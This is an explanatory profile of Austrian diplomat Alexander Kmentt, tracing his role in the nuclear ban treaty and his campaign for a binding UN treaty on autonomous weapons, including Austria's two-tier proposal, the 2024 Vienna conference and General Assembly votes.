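# Alexander Kmentt's diplomacy for a treaty on autonomous weapons

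## Alexander Kmentt and the making of the nuclear ban treaty

Alexander Kmentt is an Austrian diplomat who has worked on disarmament for most of his career. He is one of the architects of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which 122 states adopted in 2017 and which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Since then he has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, using a method he and others developed in their work on landmines and nuclear arms.

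Kmentt joined Austria's foreign ministry in 1994, with a law degree from Graz and a master's from Cambridge. From 2000 to 2004, according to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2025), he was Austria's deputy representative at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The conference, the UN's standing body for arms control negotiations, has been deadlocked since 1996. He later spent five years at the organisation preparing to verify the ban on nuclear tests, and in 2011 he became head of the ministry's directorate for disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation.

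Kmentt made his name while running the directorate. In December 2014 he ran a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons. He also developed the text that became known as the Humanitarian Pledge, which 135 states formally backed, according to the European Leadership Network's *Alexander Kmentt*. In 2016 he moved to Brussels as Austria's ambassador to the EU's Political and Security Committee, so he no longer ran the directorate when states negotiated the nuclear ban treaty. He wrote a history of the treaty, *The Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons* (2021), during a sabbatical at King's College London. He returned as director in 2021, presided over the first meeting of the treaty's parties in June 2022, and led the directorate when Austria hosted a large conference on autonomous weapons in April 2024.

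He became Austria's Permanent Representative (ambassador) to the UN in Geneva on 1 December 2025, according to UN Geneva's *Mission permanente de l'Autriche auprès de l'Office des Nations Unies*. Many pages still call him director for disarmament, usually because they predate the move.

### The weapons and the places where states discuss them

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapons system (AWS). Kmentt (2025), in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses a working definition of a weapon that, once a human has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A motion-sensor lamp works in a similar way. Once the owner switches it on, the sensor triggers the lamp for a burglar, a neighbour or a cat. With an AWS, an operator might send a drone to circle above a road, where its software matches a passing vehicle to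 its target profile and the drone strikes with nobody watching. A drone whose pilot looks at the video and fires is not an AWS, however much software it carries. UN texts often add "lethal" and use the abbreviation LAWS.

The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that meet in Geneva and negotiate protocols on particular weapons. They work by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party objects. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons, which has met regularly since 2017. Since 2023 its task has been to develop elements of a possible instrument, without settling what kind. The GGE can discuss and draft, but to go further, states need a negotiating mandate, which is a formal decision to start negotiating an agreement, with an aim and a deadline. Kmentt wants the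 result to be a legally binding instrument, a treaty or protocol that, unlike a political declaration, creates legal obligations for the states that join it.

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament and votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt (2026) told Asian and Pacific officials in April 2026 that Austria's resolutions in the Assembly "democratize" the discussion, because they bring in states that are outside the CCW or cannot afford to follow its meetings. Assembly resolutions do not generally bind states in law, but the Assembly can convene a negotiating conference over the objections of a minority, as it did for the nuclear ban.

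### The choice made over landmines

The method predates the nuclear campaign. In *Disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation as an example*, an article for an Austrian political science journal, Kmentt (2024) traces it to the mid-1990s, when Austria was among the leaders of the effort to ban anti-personnel mines. Armies defended the mines as militarily useful. Campaigners asked whether that usefulness outweighed decades of harm to civilians, including the loss of farmland and safe paths, rather than contesting it on military grounds. In Kmentt's view, the military case is hardly tenable when weighed against that harm.

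Austria and its partners also chose a strong, clear prohibition over a diluted rule with wider membership, and accepted that some states would stay out. Negotiators who want every military power to join usually have to weaken the text until each of them can accept it. Austria and its partners' choice led to the Ottawa Convention of 1997. Kmentt credits the convention with a significant fall in the use of mines, and so in civilian casualties, though he gives no figures for either. If he is right, a ban can change conduct even when important states have not signed it, because it stigmatizes the weapon.

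This approach is now called humanitarian disarmament. It means seeking weapons bans by weighing the human harm a weapon does against its military use, without the main military powers if necessary. Kmentt describes the coalition typically behind it as like-minded governments from all parts of the world working with the International Committee of the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations. The same kind of coalition went on to ban cluster munitions, and then turned to nuclear weapons.

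Kmentt attributes Austria's role to its neutrality. A NATO member has to reconcile its positions with those of its allies, above all the United States, while a neutral state has more room to press for new law. He stresses that Austria is pursuing its security interests rather than pacifism, since a small state is safer where law restrains powerful ones. The article carries a note that its opinions are his own and not necessarily the ministry's, and his 2021 and 2025 papers carry similar ones.

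### From a sentence in 2010 to a treaty in 2017

The nuclear campaign grew out of disappointment with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and, in Article VI, obliges its members to pursue disarmament. In 2000 the members agreed on 13 practical steps. That consensus did not survive the presidency of George W. Bush, according to *Reviving Hopes for Nuclear Disarmament*, a review of Kmentt's book by the political scientist Gibbons (2021). In 2010 the members agreed on a 64-item action plan but again followed through poorly, while the Obama administration began an expensive modernisation of the American arsenal.

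The 2010 conference did produce one useful sentence, in which all parties, including the nuclear powers, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". A handful of diplomats, some of whom had worked on mines and cluster munitions, saw that they could use it to shift the debate away from deterrence. In that debate, the question was whether nuclear weapons keep rivals from attacking each other, and the states that owned the weapons were the experts. In *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, Kmentt (2021) argues instead from the effects of nuclear explosions. Because these would cross borders and no one could adequately help the victims, the security of every state is at stake, including that of bystanders. He reasons that it is therefore fair to ask whether a policy that runs such a risk is responsible, and that if the nuclear powers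 cannot or will not disarm, other states have both a right and a duty to act themselves.

Next the campaigners gathered evidence in public. Norway, a NATO member, paid for civil society groups to work on the theme and in March 2013 hosted a conference in Oslo, attended by delegations from 127 states. Mexico hosted a second conference in Nayarit in 2014, and Austria hosted the Vienna conference later that year. Attendance grew each time. Speakers presented research on what detonations would do to human bodies, the climate and harvests, and on the occasions when nuclear weapons had nearly gone off or nearly been used. Many of the diplomats at the conferences had never followed nuclear policy.

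The five NPT nuclear powers boycotted Oslo, saying in a joint statement that it would distract from their own approach to disarmament. This seems to have been a mistake. According to VCDNP's *The Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons* (2021), Kmentt argued at the launch of his book that the early refusal to talk about consequences energised the movement and mobilised the states without nuclear weapons. He has an interest in that reading, but Gibbons found the same point in the other book she reviewed, by the activist Ray Acheson.

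The conferences did not commit governments to anything, so the organisers asked states to endorse two texts. The milder one, a joint statement of concern about humanitarian consequences, had the support of 159 states by 2015. Austria issued the stronger one, the Humanitarian Pledge, at the close of the Vienna conference. The 135 states that supported it undertook to look for ways to fill what they saw as a legal gap around the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons. Support fell by less than one might expect between the two texts, and the organisers learned roughly how many governments would support negotiations if someone proposed them.

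They took that proposal to the General Assembly. An open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state may attend, did preparatory work in 2016. In October of that year the First Committee voted to start negotiations in 2017, and the full Assembly confirmed the mandate in its resolution 71/258. Austria voted in favour, as Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Austria* notes. The venue mattered because the Conference on Disarmament and the NPT's review conferences work by consensus, so a single nuclear power could have stopped the project in either.

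Those powers stayed away from the negotiations. Their absence had a drawback, discussed below, but it also meant that no participating state needed an exception, and the treaty contains none. It bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, among other things. Governments kept control of the wording, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, the umbrella group that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the effort, did not get everything it asked for. On 7 July 2017, a little over four years after the Oslo conference, 122 states adopted the text. It needed 50 ratifications to take effect. Honduras supplied the fiftieth, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021 (Kmentt, 2023, *The ban treaty, two years after*).

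### The dispute over what the treaty is worth

By the end of November 2026 the TPNW had 75 parties and 26 other signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report. Kmentt wrote in 2024 that two thirds of UN members support the treaty. That figure must include states that sympathise with the treaty but have not ratified it, since well under half of UN members have done so. All nine nuclear-armed states were absent when the parties opened their first review conference in November 2026. The countries under the American nuclear umbrella were also absent, which Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists as the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan. Norway, a NATO member, is therefore outside the treaty, although it started the conferences that led to it.

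Critics see the absence of nuclear-armed states as a decisive objection to the treaty. Germany told the UN working group in February 2016 that it was unrealistic to expect effective disarmament "without engaging those States that possess nuclear weapons". On the day the treaty was adopted, the US State Department called it at best a distraction and at worst a cause of deeper political division.

Kmentt quotes and answers both objections in his 2021 paper. He grants that the treaty cannot remove any warheads while the states that own them stay out. But he finds the German argument circular: states with nuclear weapons refuse to join because the treaty will not work, and their refusal is why it will not work. He says a prohibition comes before elimination and prepares for it by creating the legal basis for states to disarm once they are ready, and he points to the conventions on biological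 and chemical weapons. A ban was also the only potentially transformative step that states without nuclear weapons could take by themselves. He answers the charge of distraction by asking what the treaty is supposed to distract from, since the nuclear powers were not taking the other steps either.

The last point is hard to dispute. The comparison with biological and chemical weapons is weaker than he suggests, because Washington and Moscow helped negotiate and joined both conventions. Those treaties show that a ban can come before the stockpiles are gone, but not that it can bring in powers that rejected it from the start.

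Critics have also complained that the treaty puts pressure only on democracies, where campaigners can operate, and so helps autocracies. Kmentt replies that the TPNW is directed against a weapon, not any state or alliance, and that open societies also argue more about human rights and climate change. He adds that progress is more likely to come from democratic debate than from closed systems. He is probably right about this, but he concedes much of the complaint by saying it.

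Critics also charge that the treaty ignores the security environment, and Kmentt has a stronger answer to this. He writes that there will always be some imbalance between rivals, so a government that waits for a calmer world before disarming will always have an excuse not to. Many states without nuclear weapons are in regions at least as dangerous as those of the states that claim to need them.

Events since then have favoured neither side. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The step-by-step approach that the nuclear powers had recommended instead of a ban has therefore produced little. The ban has not restrained the nuclear powers either, and UN officials expect the world's stockpile of more than 12,000 warheads to grow. The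 TPNW's parties closed their own review conference on 4 December with a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (Jiji Press, 2026, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*).

In the 2024 article, Kmentt writes that the nuclear-armed states and their allies are moving in the opposite direction from the treaty, and that Russia's threats over Ukraine have led governments to rely more on deterrence. He thinks reversing the trend, "if it is possible at all", will take a long effort to change how people talk and think about nuclear weapons. Gibbons, who is not a campaigner for the treaty, says that none of its negotiators expected it to eliminate nuclear weapons quickly.

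## Making the case for a binding treaty

Campaigners against landmines and nuclear weapons could point to documented harm. Autonomous weapons had no comparable record of victims when Austria took up the subject, so Kmentt has had to argue largely from their likely effects. He has also had to be clear about what a treaty would forbid, because armies have relied for decades on some weapons that select targets automatically, and few governments would give those up.

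### What Austria wants in the treaty

Austria set out its proposal when the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report that the General Assembly had requested. In its submission, Austria supports the two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest.

Austria would ban any system whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control. It argues that such a weapon would violate international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, whose rules include a requirement that attackers distinguish civilians from combatants. Austria would also ban systems that select and attack people in ways that violate human dignity, the principles of humanity or the "dictates of public conscience".

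The State of Palestine asked for a ban on every autonomous system that targets humans directly, whereas Austria's wording implies that there might be an acceptable way to do so. Few states would have supported a stricter text. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 58 submissions from states and groups of states, and only 12 mentioned a ban on systems that target people (*Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241*, 2024).

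All other autonomous weapons would have to stay under "meaningful human control". By this Austria means that users understand how the weapon works and have assessed the place and situation in which they will use it. They use that knowledge to limit how long it operates, over what area, how many times it may attack and what types of target. No one has to approve each strike, since a weapon that waited for approval would not be autonomous, but the operator must be able to foresee the effects and judge them on legal and moral grounds. Developers and armies would have to repeat these checks whenever the system changes, for instance when engineers retrain its software on new data.

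An anti-missile battery shows how the regulated tier would work. In automatic mode, a battery such as the American Patriot can detect an incoming missile and fire at it with no further human decision, so it fits Austria's definition of an autonomous weapon. Several states told the UN that such defences should not count as autonomous weapons, because they are defensive and run on fixed rules rather than probabilities. The practical result under Austria's scheme would be much the same. The battery would remain legal because the crew know how it will react, it guards a known area, and it fires only at objects that fly like missiles. But the crew would have to reassess the settings if, say, airliners began to cross the area.

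If soldiers sent a drone over a town to attack anyone its trained software recognised as a person, they could not predict whom it would strike, so the drone would fall under the ban on uncontrollable systems. Software that reliably distinguished soldiers from civilians might remove that objection, but the drone would still select human beings from sensor data, and Austria could still object on grounds of dignity.

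The hardest cases lie between these two, where a weapon's legality depends on how people use it. A commander can foresee roughly what will happen if a drone looks for tanks over an empty stretch of front for twenty minutes, but not if the same drone looks for them over a city for two days.

Austria also wants to drop the word "lethal", since IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death. It called 2026 an appropriate date for concluding the treaty. In April 2024 the Austrian parliament had adopted an all-party motion urging the government to work for such a treaty.

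### Kmentt's reasons

Kmentt made his fullest recent case for a binding treaty in an April 2026 speech to Asian and Pacific officials at a meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum. He began by saying that the principles of IHL "were written for humans" and that someone has to translate them for autonomous warfare in a way that ties the effects of force to human agency. Otherwise, when a machine strikes the wrong target, the programmer, the commander and the operator can each blame one of the others. Austria's submission sets out the rule that states cannot transfer accountability to machines or algorithms.

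He also fears an arms race, less because it would multiply weapons than because competition would weaken the rules, which he called a "race to the bottom". An army that keeps a person in the decision will be slower than a rival that does not, and so will be tempted to drop the safeguard too. A related danger is escalation, for example if two sides' systems respond to each other before anyone can intervene. Austria adds that autonomous weapons could make governments more willing to start a war. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explained at an April 2024 webinar, where Kmentt also spoke, that this is because commanders may think they are risking fewer of their own troops (VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024)).

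Fear of proliferation sets this campaign apart from the nuclear one. Autonomous weapons "are not WMD", Kmentt told the forum. Companies will sell them at relatively low prices, and they will spread easily, including to armed groups. This gives states without such weapons a good reason to care about them. It also limits what any treaty can do, because armed groups do not sign treaties, and a treaty would affect them only through the states that supply or police them.

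His remaining legal point is that police and border forces may use these weapons outside war, where human rights law sets much tighter limits on killing than IHL does. The experts in Geneva have concentrated on IHL and largely left human rights aside.

*Disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation as an example*, Kmentt's 2024 article on neutrality, contains only one paragraph on autonomous weapons. In it, he describes algorithms that identify targets and thus "decide" (his quotation marks) over life and death. His main worry there is that engineers are developing these capabilities very fast while work on international rules advances slowly. He thinks Austria's neutrality may be an advantage here too. At the webinar, he also raised the ethical question of which kinds of control people must never give up to machines.

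### How urgent is it?

Kmentt said in the 2026 speech that autonomous weapons and military AI are "no science-fiction" but "a reality". Three reported cases bear on that claim.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel was using an AI program called Lavender to identify people to kill in Gaza. *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine* (Tirone, 2024) noted that Israel disputed the story. Even if the report is accurate, a program that proposes names for humans to approve is not an autonomous weapon. The State of Palestine argues that if an operator clicks a button without considering any further information, the effect is the same as if nobody had been there, and it wants the treaty to treat such "nominal human input" as no intervention at all. The case supports regulating how armies use AI, but it does not show that autonomous weapons are already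 in use.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* in June 2026 that about two years earlier Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, using a "Terminator mode" in which the software attacked whatever it found in a set area. If his account is accurate, the weapons were fully autonomous. Nobody watched the attack. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

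The story spread widely, but the coverage traces back to this one man. He says he has first-hand knowledge of the test but that his current company took no part in it (PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still used the words "if confirmed" in August. Ukraine's rules prohibit full autonomy at the final stage of targeting, so the army has little reason to confirm the test.

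The strike in Zaporizhzhia, also in Ukraine, left more evidence. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and forensic experts believe that its operators programmed it to fly to the station, where its software would pick out the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Kramer (2026) gave this account in *The New York Times*, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The drones used in these attacks had no antennas. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside them, of a type that costs a few hundred dollars. They could read the stored terrain images and target-recognition code on the one from the fatal strike because neither was encrypted.

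The evidence has gaps. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and that the fatal one does not appear in the article. A missing antenna does not prove much by itself, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. So the finding depends heavily on the code, which Ukrainian experts examined and described. Nvidia did confirm from photographs that the modules were its own.

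If the account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon under Kmentt's definition, although people had narrowed its choice to one petrol station. It is less clear that its autonomy caused the three deaths. The drone flew into a wall, as one steered by coordinates might have done, and its software did not mistake the victims for a target.

Both Ukrainian cases became public only after Kmentt's speech, and they make his claim more plausible than it seemed in April, but they do not show widespread use. According to Meduza, the only machine vision either army uses at scale locks onto a target an operator has already chosen. The low price of the parts is a stronger argument for urgency. Nvidia does not sell these minicomputers in Russia, but Russian engineers evidently obtain them, and armed groups may soon be able to build whatever those engineers can build from such parts.

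### The Bloomberg interview

In April 2024, Kmentt told Tirone, a Bloomberg reporter, that "a classical approach to arms control doesn't work" for autonomous weapons because they are "a combination of dual-use technologies" and not a single weapons system. Tirone also paraphrased him as saying that enforcing export controls and humanitarian law could help to limit their spread. Tirone inferred that countries might have to muddle through with existing legal tools rather than strike a new "magnum opus" treaty.

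The quoted words are compatible with the call for a treaty. Austria's proposed treaty would govern what people do with the technology rather than limit the hardware. Classical arms control limits objects that inspectors can count, such as missiles, but that will not work for cameras and chips that also go into delivery drones. Two weeks before the interview, Kmentt and the other webinar speakers had agreed that a treaty should define the human role rather than the technology, which changes too fast.

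Austria's submission in the following weeks demanded a treaty by 2026, which is harder to reconcile with Tirone's inference. But Tirone wrote that countries may be "forced" to make do, which is a forecast rather than a preference, and a diplomat can campaign for a treaty while doubting that it will come soon.

### The opponents' case and the replies

Russia, the United States and Israel argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. They say it forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so systems that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants are already illegal and the others need no ban. Russia places responsibility on the official who assigns the task and gives the order. Israel goes further in the United Nations report, stating that no rule of international law requires human control over weapons. It regards such control as at most a means of obeying the law.

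In 2024, Washington told the UN that talk of "control" obscures the issue, which is whether a machine carries out its commander's intention. With six allies, it also proposed draft articles that spell out how existing law applies. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the Trump administration vowed in its 2025 security strategy that America will dominate autonomous weapons, so a better legal argument may not persuade Washington now.

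The ICRC replies that states read the existing law differently, and that new rules would settle what it requires. It concedes that IHL does not always require control over the weapon itself, but insists that the law does require control over the effects of each attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) adds in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and the operators in Zaporizhzhia chose a category of target rather than a specific victim. If a jammed drone kills someone nobody expected it to, its commander will probably never face prosecution.

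This argument is convincing for individual guilt but less so for states, which are responsible for their armed forces whatever the operator intended. Zaporizhzhia is also an awkward example, because the law already forbids attacks on civilian petrol stations, whether a pilot or a program selects the target.

Another objection is that rules are premature while nobody agrees on what they would cover. India wants the experts to give priority to definitions, and Russia calls even "rules of conduct" premature. These weapons are hard to define. FIIA's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026) attributes the lack of a common definition partly to how fast the technology is developing, and notes that a weapon can be autonomous without any AI. A careless definition might ban air defences or fail to cover weapons developed in the next decade.

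Several states answer that negotiators can settle the definition as they draft the prohibitions. Ireland argues that autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, so the treaty should describe the function, not the technology. Russia rejects a purely functional definition and proposes one that covers only fully autonomous uncrewed weapons "other than ammunition". A state could claim that a drone that blows itself up is ammunition, and under that reading the treaty would not cover the Zaporizhzhia drone.

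The argument against a ban with the most moral weight is that autonomous weapons could be more precise. Machines do not tire or panic. Russia says they can make fewer errors than human operators, and the United States says weapons with "smart" features can hit military targets with less risk to civilians. Some experts go further and would require AI in future weapons, because an artillery shell lands with no check on what is below it. If they are right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

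Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), concludes that Russia's AI-assisted weapons have not improved its compliance with the law. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians in Ukraine in 2025 and injured 3,288, 120 per cent more casualties than the year before. But human pilots flew many of these drones using live video, and some deliberately chased civilians, so the figures are also evidence against the idea that human control alone protects people.

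A better reply is that Austria's rules would still permit precise autonomous weapons against objects. The remaining dispute is about targeting people, and no data on accuracy will resolve it. Austria holds that a machine that targets people can violate human dignity however accurate it is. Russia answers that principles of humanity and public conscience cannot by themselves justify a ban.

Compliance would also be hard to check. A drone that waits for an operator's command may look the same as one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Investigators could read the code in Zaporizhzhia only because the Russians had left it unencrypted. Russia also rejects a mandatory international procedure for legal reviews of new weapons as futile, since states conduct these reviews themselves and need not publish the results.

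In its submission, Austria proposes regular reviews of how states carry out the treaty but does not say who would inspect what. Supporters can fairly answer that much of international humanitarian law works without inspectors, and that the landmine ban relied on stigma. But stigma depends on people seeing violations, and after a strike by a jammed drone there may be no record of what it detected or why it attacked.

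Alexander Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, thinks both camps have framed the choice badly. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, he argues that governments are weighing many options between a treaty and nothing, including political declarations and guidance on how existing law applies. The 2024 submissions support him. Stop Killer Robots counted 47 that favoured some form of prohibition or regulation and 35 that clearly favoured a binding treaty, so at least 12 wanted rules without clearly asking for a treaty.

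Blanchard also notes the counter-argument that a modest agreement may use up the chance of a stronger one. Kmentt's record on landmines and nuclear weapons puts him on that side. But in April 2026 he endorsed the Geneva experts' draft as the basis for negotiations, although it came from a forum where any state can block a decision. Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds the experts' latest report too weak because it places no responsibility on the companies that build the weapons and does not solve the problem of the jammed drone. Kmentt seems ready to compromise on the content as long as the result is binding.

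## Gathering a majority at the Vienna conference and in the General Assembly

Austria needed other governments' support to turn a proposal into a treaty, and it sought that support much as the nuclear campaigners had. In 2022, 70 states supported a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN. Regional conferences followed, then a large conference in Vienna. Since 2023, the General Assembly's First Committee has voted every autumn on a resolution about these weapons.

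### The regional conferences

Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference in February 2023. Luxembourg followed in April and Trinidad and Tobago in September, and the Philippines and Sierra Leone held theirs before the Vienna conference of April 2024. In *Vienna Conference*, Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, credits the series with several regional declarations. The best known, the Belén Communiqué from Costa Rica, calls for a binding treaty. According to Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* (2024), 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries signed it, as many as the region has in the UN. Caribbean governments issued their own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago, as did West African governments in Sierra Leone.

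Such texts help a small group of sponsors. A foreign ministry with one or two officials for all of disarmament can hardly study every draft from Geneva, but it can adopt a position its neighbours have already agreed. The hosts, Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, also became partners. All three joined the eleven-country group that tabled the first Assembly resolution, and their officials co-moderated panels in Vienna. Their involvement made it harder for opponents to dismiss the project as European. The sponsors also listed the first three conferences in the resolution by host and date, so many delegates were voting for a text that recognised their own region's work.

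Although the communiqué had covered the whole region, Nicaragua abstained in the Assembly in 2024 and 2025, and Argentina abstained in 2025.

### "Humanity at the Crossroads"

Austria held its conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", in Vienna's Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) reports more than 1,000 participants, including officials from 144 countries. Computer Weekly gives slightly lower figures. Campaigners had met the day before at a forum that Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian Red Cross and the peace organisation PAX arranged with the Austrian government. Governments that oppose a treaty, or are unsure they want one, also attended the conference. The American, Russian, Chinese, British and Turkish delegations were among the 56 that made statements.

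In the conference's best-known line, Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, said, "This is the Oppenheimer moment of our generation," referring to the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb. He added that the window for preventive action was closing. Computer Weekly also paraphrased him as wanting a complete ban on weapons that can operate without human input. That sounds broader than the two-tier approach his ministry put to the UN, under which many weapons could still attack without anyone approving each strike, but the difference may come only from the paraphrase.

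Kmentt's part was less public. His directorate was responsible for organising the conference. According to the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an Austrian official and a diplomat from another country moderated each of the four expert panels. Kmentt's deputy and a Dutch official moderated the first, on how new technology is changing warfare. The second panel covered human control and accountability under the law, and the third covered human dignity and the ethics of algorithms. Kmentt and Christian Guillermet Fernández, Costa Rica's ambassador in Geneva, moderated the fourth, on how the handling of autonomous weapons will shape relations between people and technology in general. Kmentt also spoke at the close of the conference.

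Several speakers made arguments that Kmentt had used about nuclear weapons. Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, pointed out that treaties on mines and chemical weapons save lives even though some states never ratified them. Norway's state secretary, Eivind Vad Petersson, said that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons but that a binding instrument should clarify how. His support mattered because Norway, a NATO member, had stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty. On the legal panel, Richard Moyes of Article 36 argued that people using a weapon must understand the system and the place where they use it. At a side event, he said national weapon reviews were useful but inadequate by themselves.

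Austria closed the conference with a Chair's summary. In it, Schallenberg described a "strong convergence" on the two-tier approach, under which states should explicitly prohibit systems that they cannot use lawfully or that are ethically unacceptable, and regulate the rest. The summary also lists speakers' points, including that "targeting people is the most pressing ethical issue". Austria's own proposal would not ban all such targeting.

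A host writes a chair's summary on its own authority, so the text does not commit anyone else. Austria invited governments to associate themselves with the key points, which it planned to send to the UN Secretary-General for his report. Klare writes that most states at the conference, including Belgium, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa, favoured negotiating a treaty, preferably through the General Assembly. By his account, Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States still thought the CCW was the best place for the discussion.

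A conference like the one in Vienna in 2024 can get ministers to take a public position and show the host how much support there is. It cannot adopt a treaty or instruct anyone to negotiate one. Kmentt's 2014 nuclear conference in Vienna, which also lacked these powers, led to the Humanitarian Pledge, but the 2024 conference produced no equivalent.

In VCDNP's *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024), Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, a research intern, thought that the organisers wanted states to break with the existing talks. He warned that a strict treaty drawn up without the hesitant states might wreck those talks and have little practical effect. He preferred a lenient binding treaty with stricter voluntary measures beside it, though he admitted that this might not give the treaty's supporters what they want either. Austria did not break with the talks, and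 its resolutions in the Assembly have kept supporting the Geneva experts, which has annoyed some campaigners.

### The resolutions of 2023 and 2024

Kmentt took the issue to the Assembly as well because he wanted to "democratize" the discussion. More than 60 UN members are outside the CCW, and he told the officials at the ASEAN forum that membership was especially low in their region. He also wanted governments to discuss matters that the experts in Geneva had largely left aside, such as proliferation and the effects on peace and security. Finally, he wanted the resolutions to put pressure on the experts by setting out what the rest of the world expected of them.

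The table shows the votes for, votes against and abstentions in the First Committee in the autumn and then in the full Assembly, usually in December.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
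| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Austria tabled the first resolution with Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. By the committee vote, the group behind it had grown to 43 states besides Austria, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). In the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons from governments, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry, and to publish them with a report. That request led to the 2024 report in which Austria set out its proposal. The resolution does not call for a treaty, and it even allows that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances, which is close to what opponents of a ban say.

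Niger also voted against the resolution in the First Committee, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, but abstained in December. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey abstained both times. The United States voted yes. The total was lower in the full Assembly mostly because of absences. The United Nations roll call lists 26 members as not voting, including Sierra Leone, a sponsor of the resolution.

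Austria had 27 co-sponsors for the second resolution, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). This time the Assembly mandated informal consultations in New York. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots welcomed them as the first talks on the subject to include all states.

The 166 votes in favour are the most any of these resolutions has received. Some opposition also softened, with India moving from no to abstention and Mali from no to yes. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, which had all voted yes in 2023, abstained in 2024. Ukraine is at war, and the other five are NATO members on the alliance's eastern flank. They may have been wary of a process that could end in limits on weapons they expect to need. Of the six, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

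### The New York consultations

The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. About half the UN's members attended, 96 states in all, which made the discussion more democratic than before but far from universal. The opening session included the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the Geneva group of experts, then briefed delegations on the group's work. Later sessions covered the Secretary-General's report, the regional conferences, and legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions.

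The choice of experts fitted Kmentt's wish to go beyond the law of armed conflict. The UN human rights office opened the legal session, and a speaker from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime helped open the security session.

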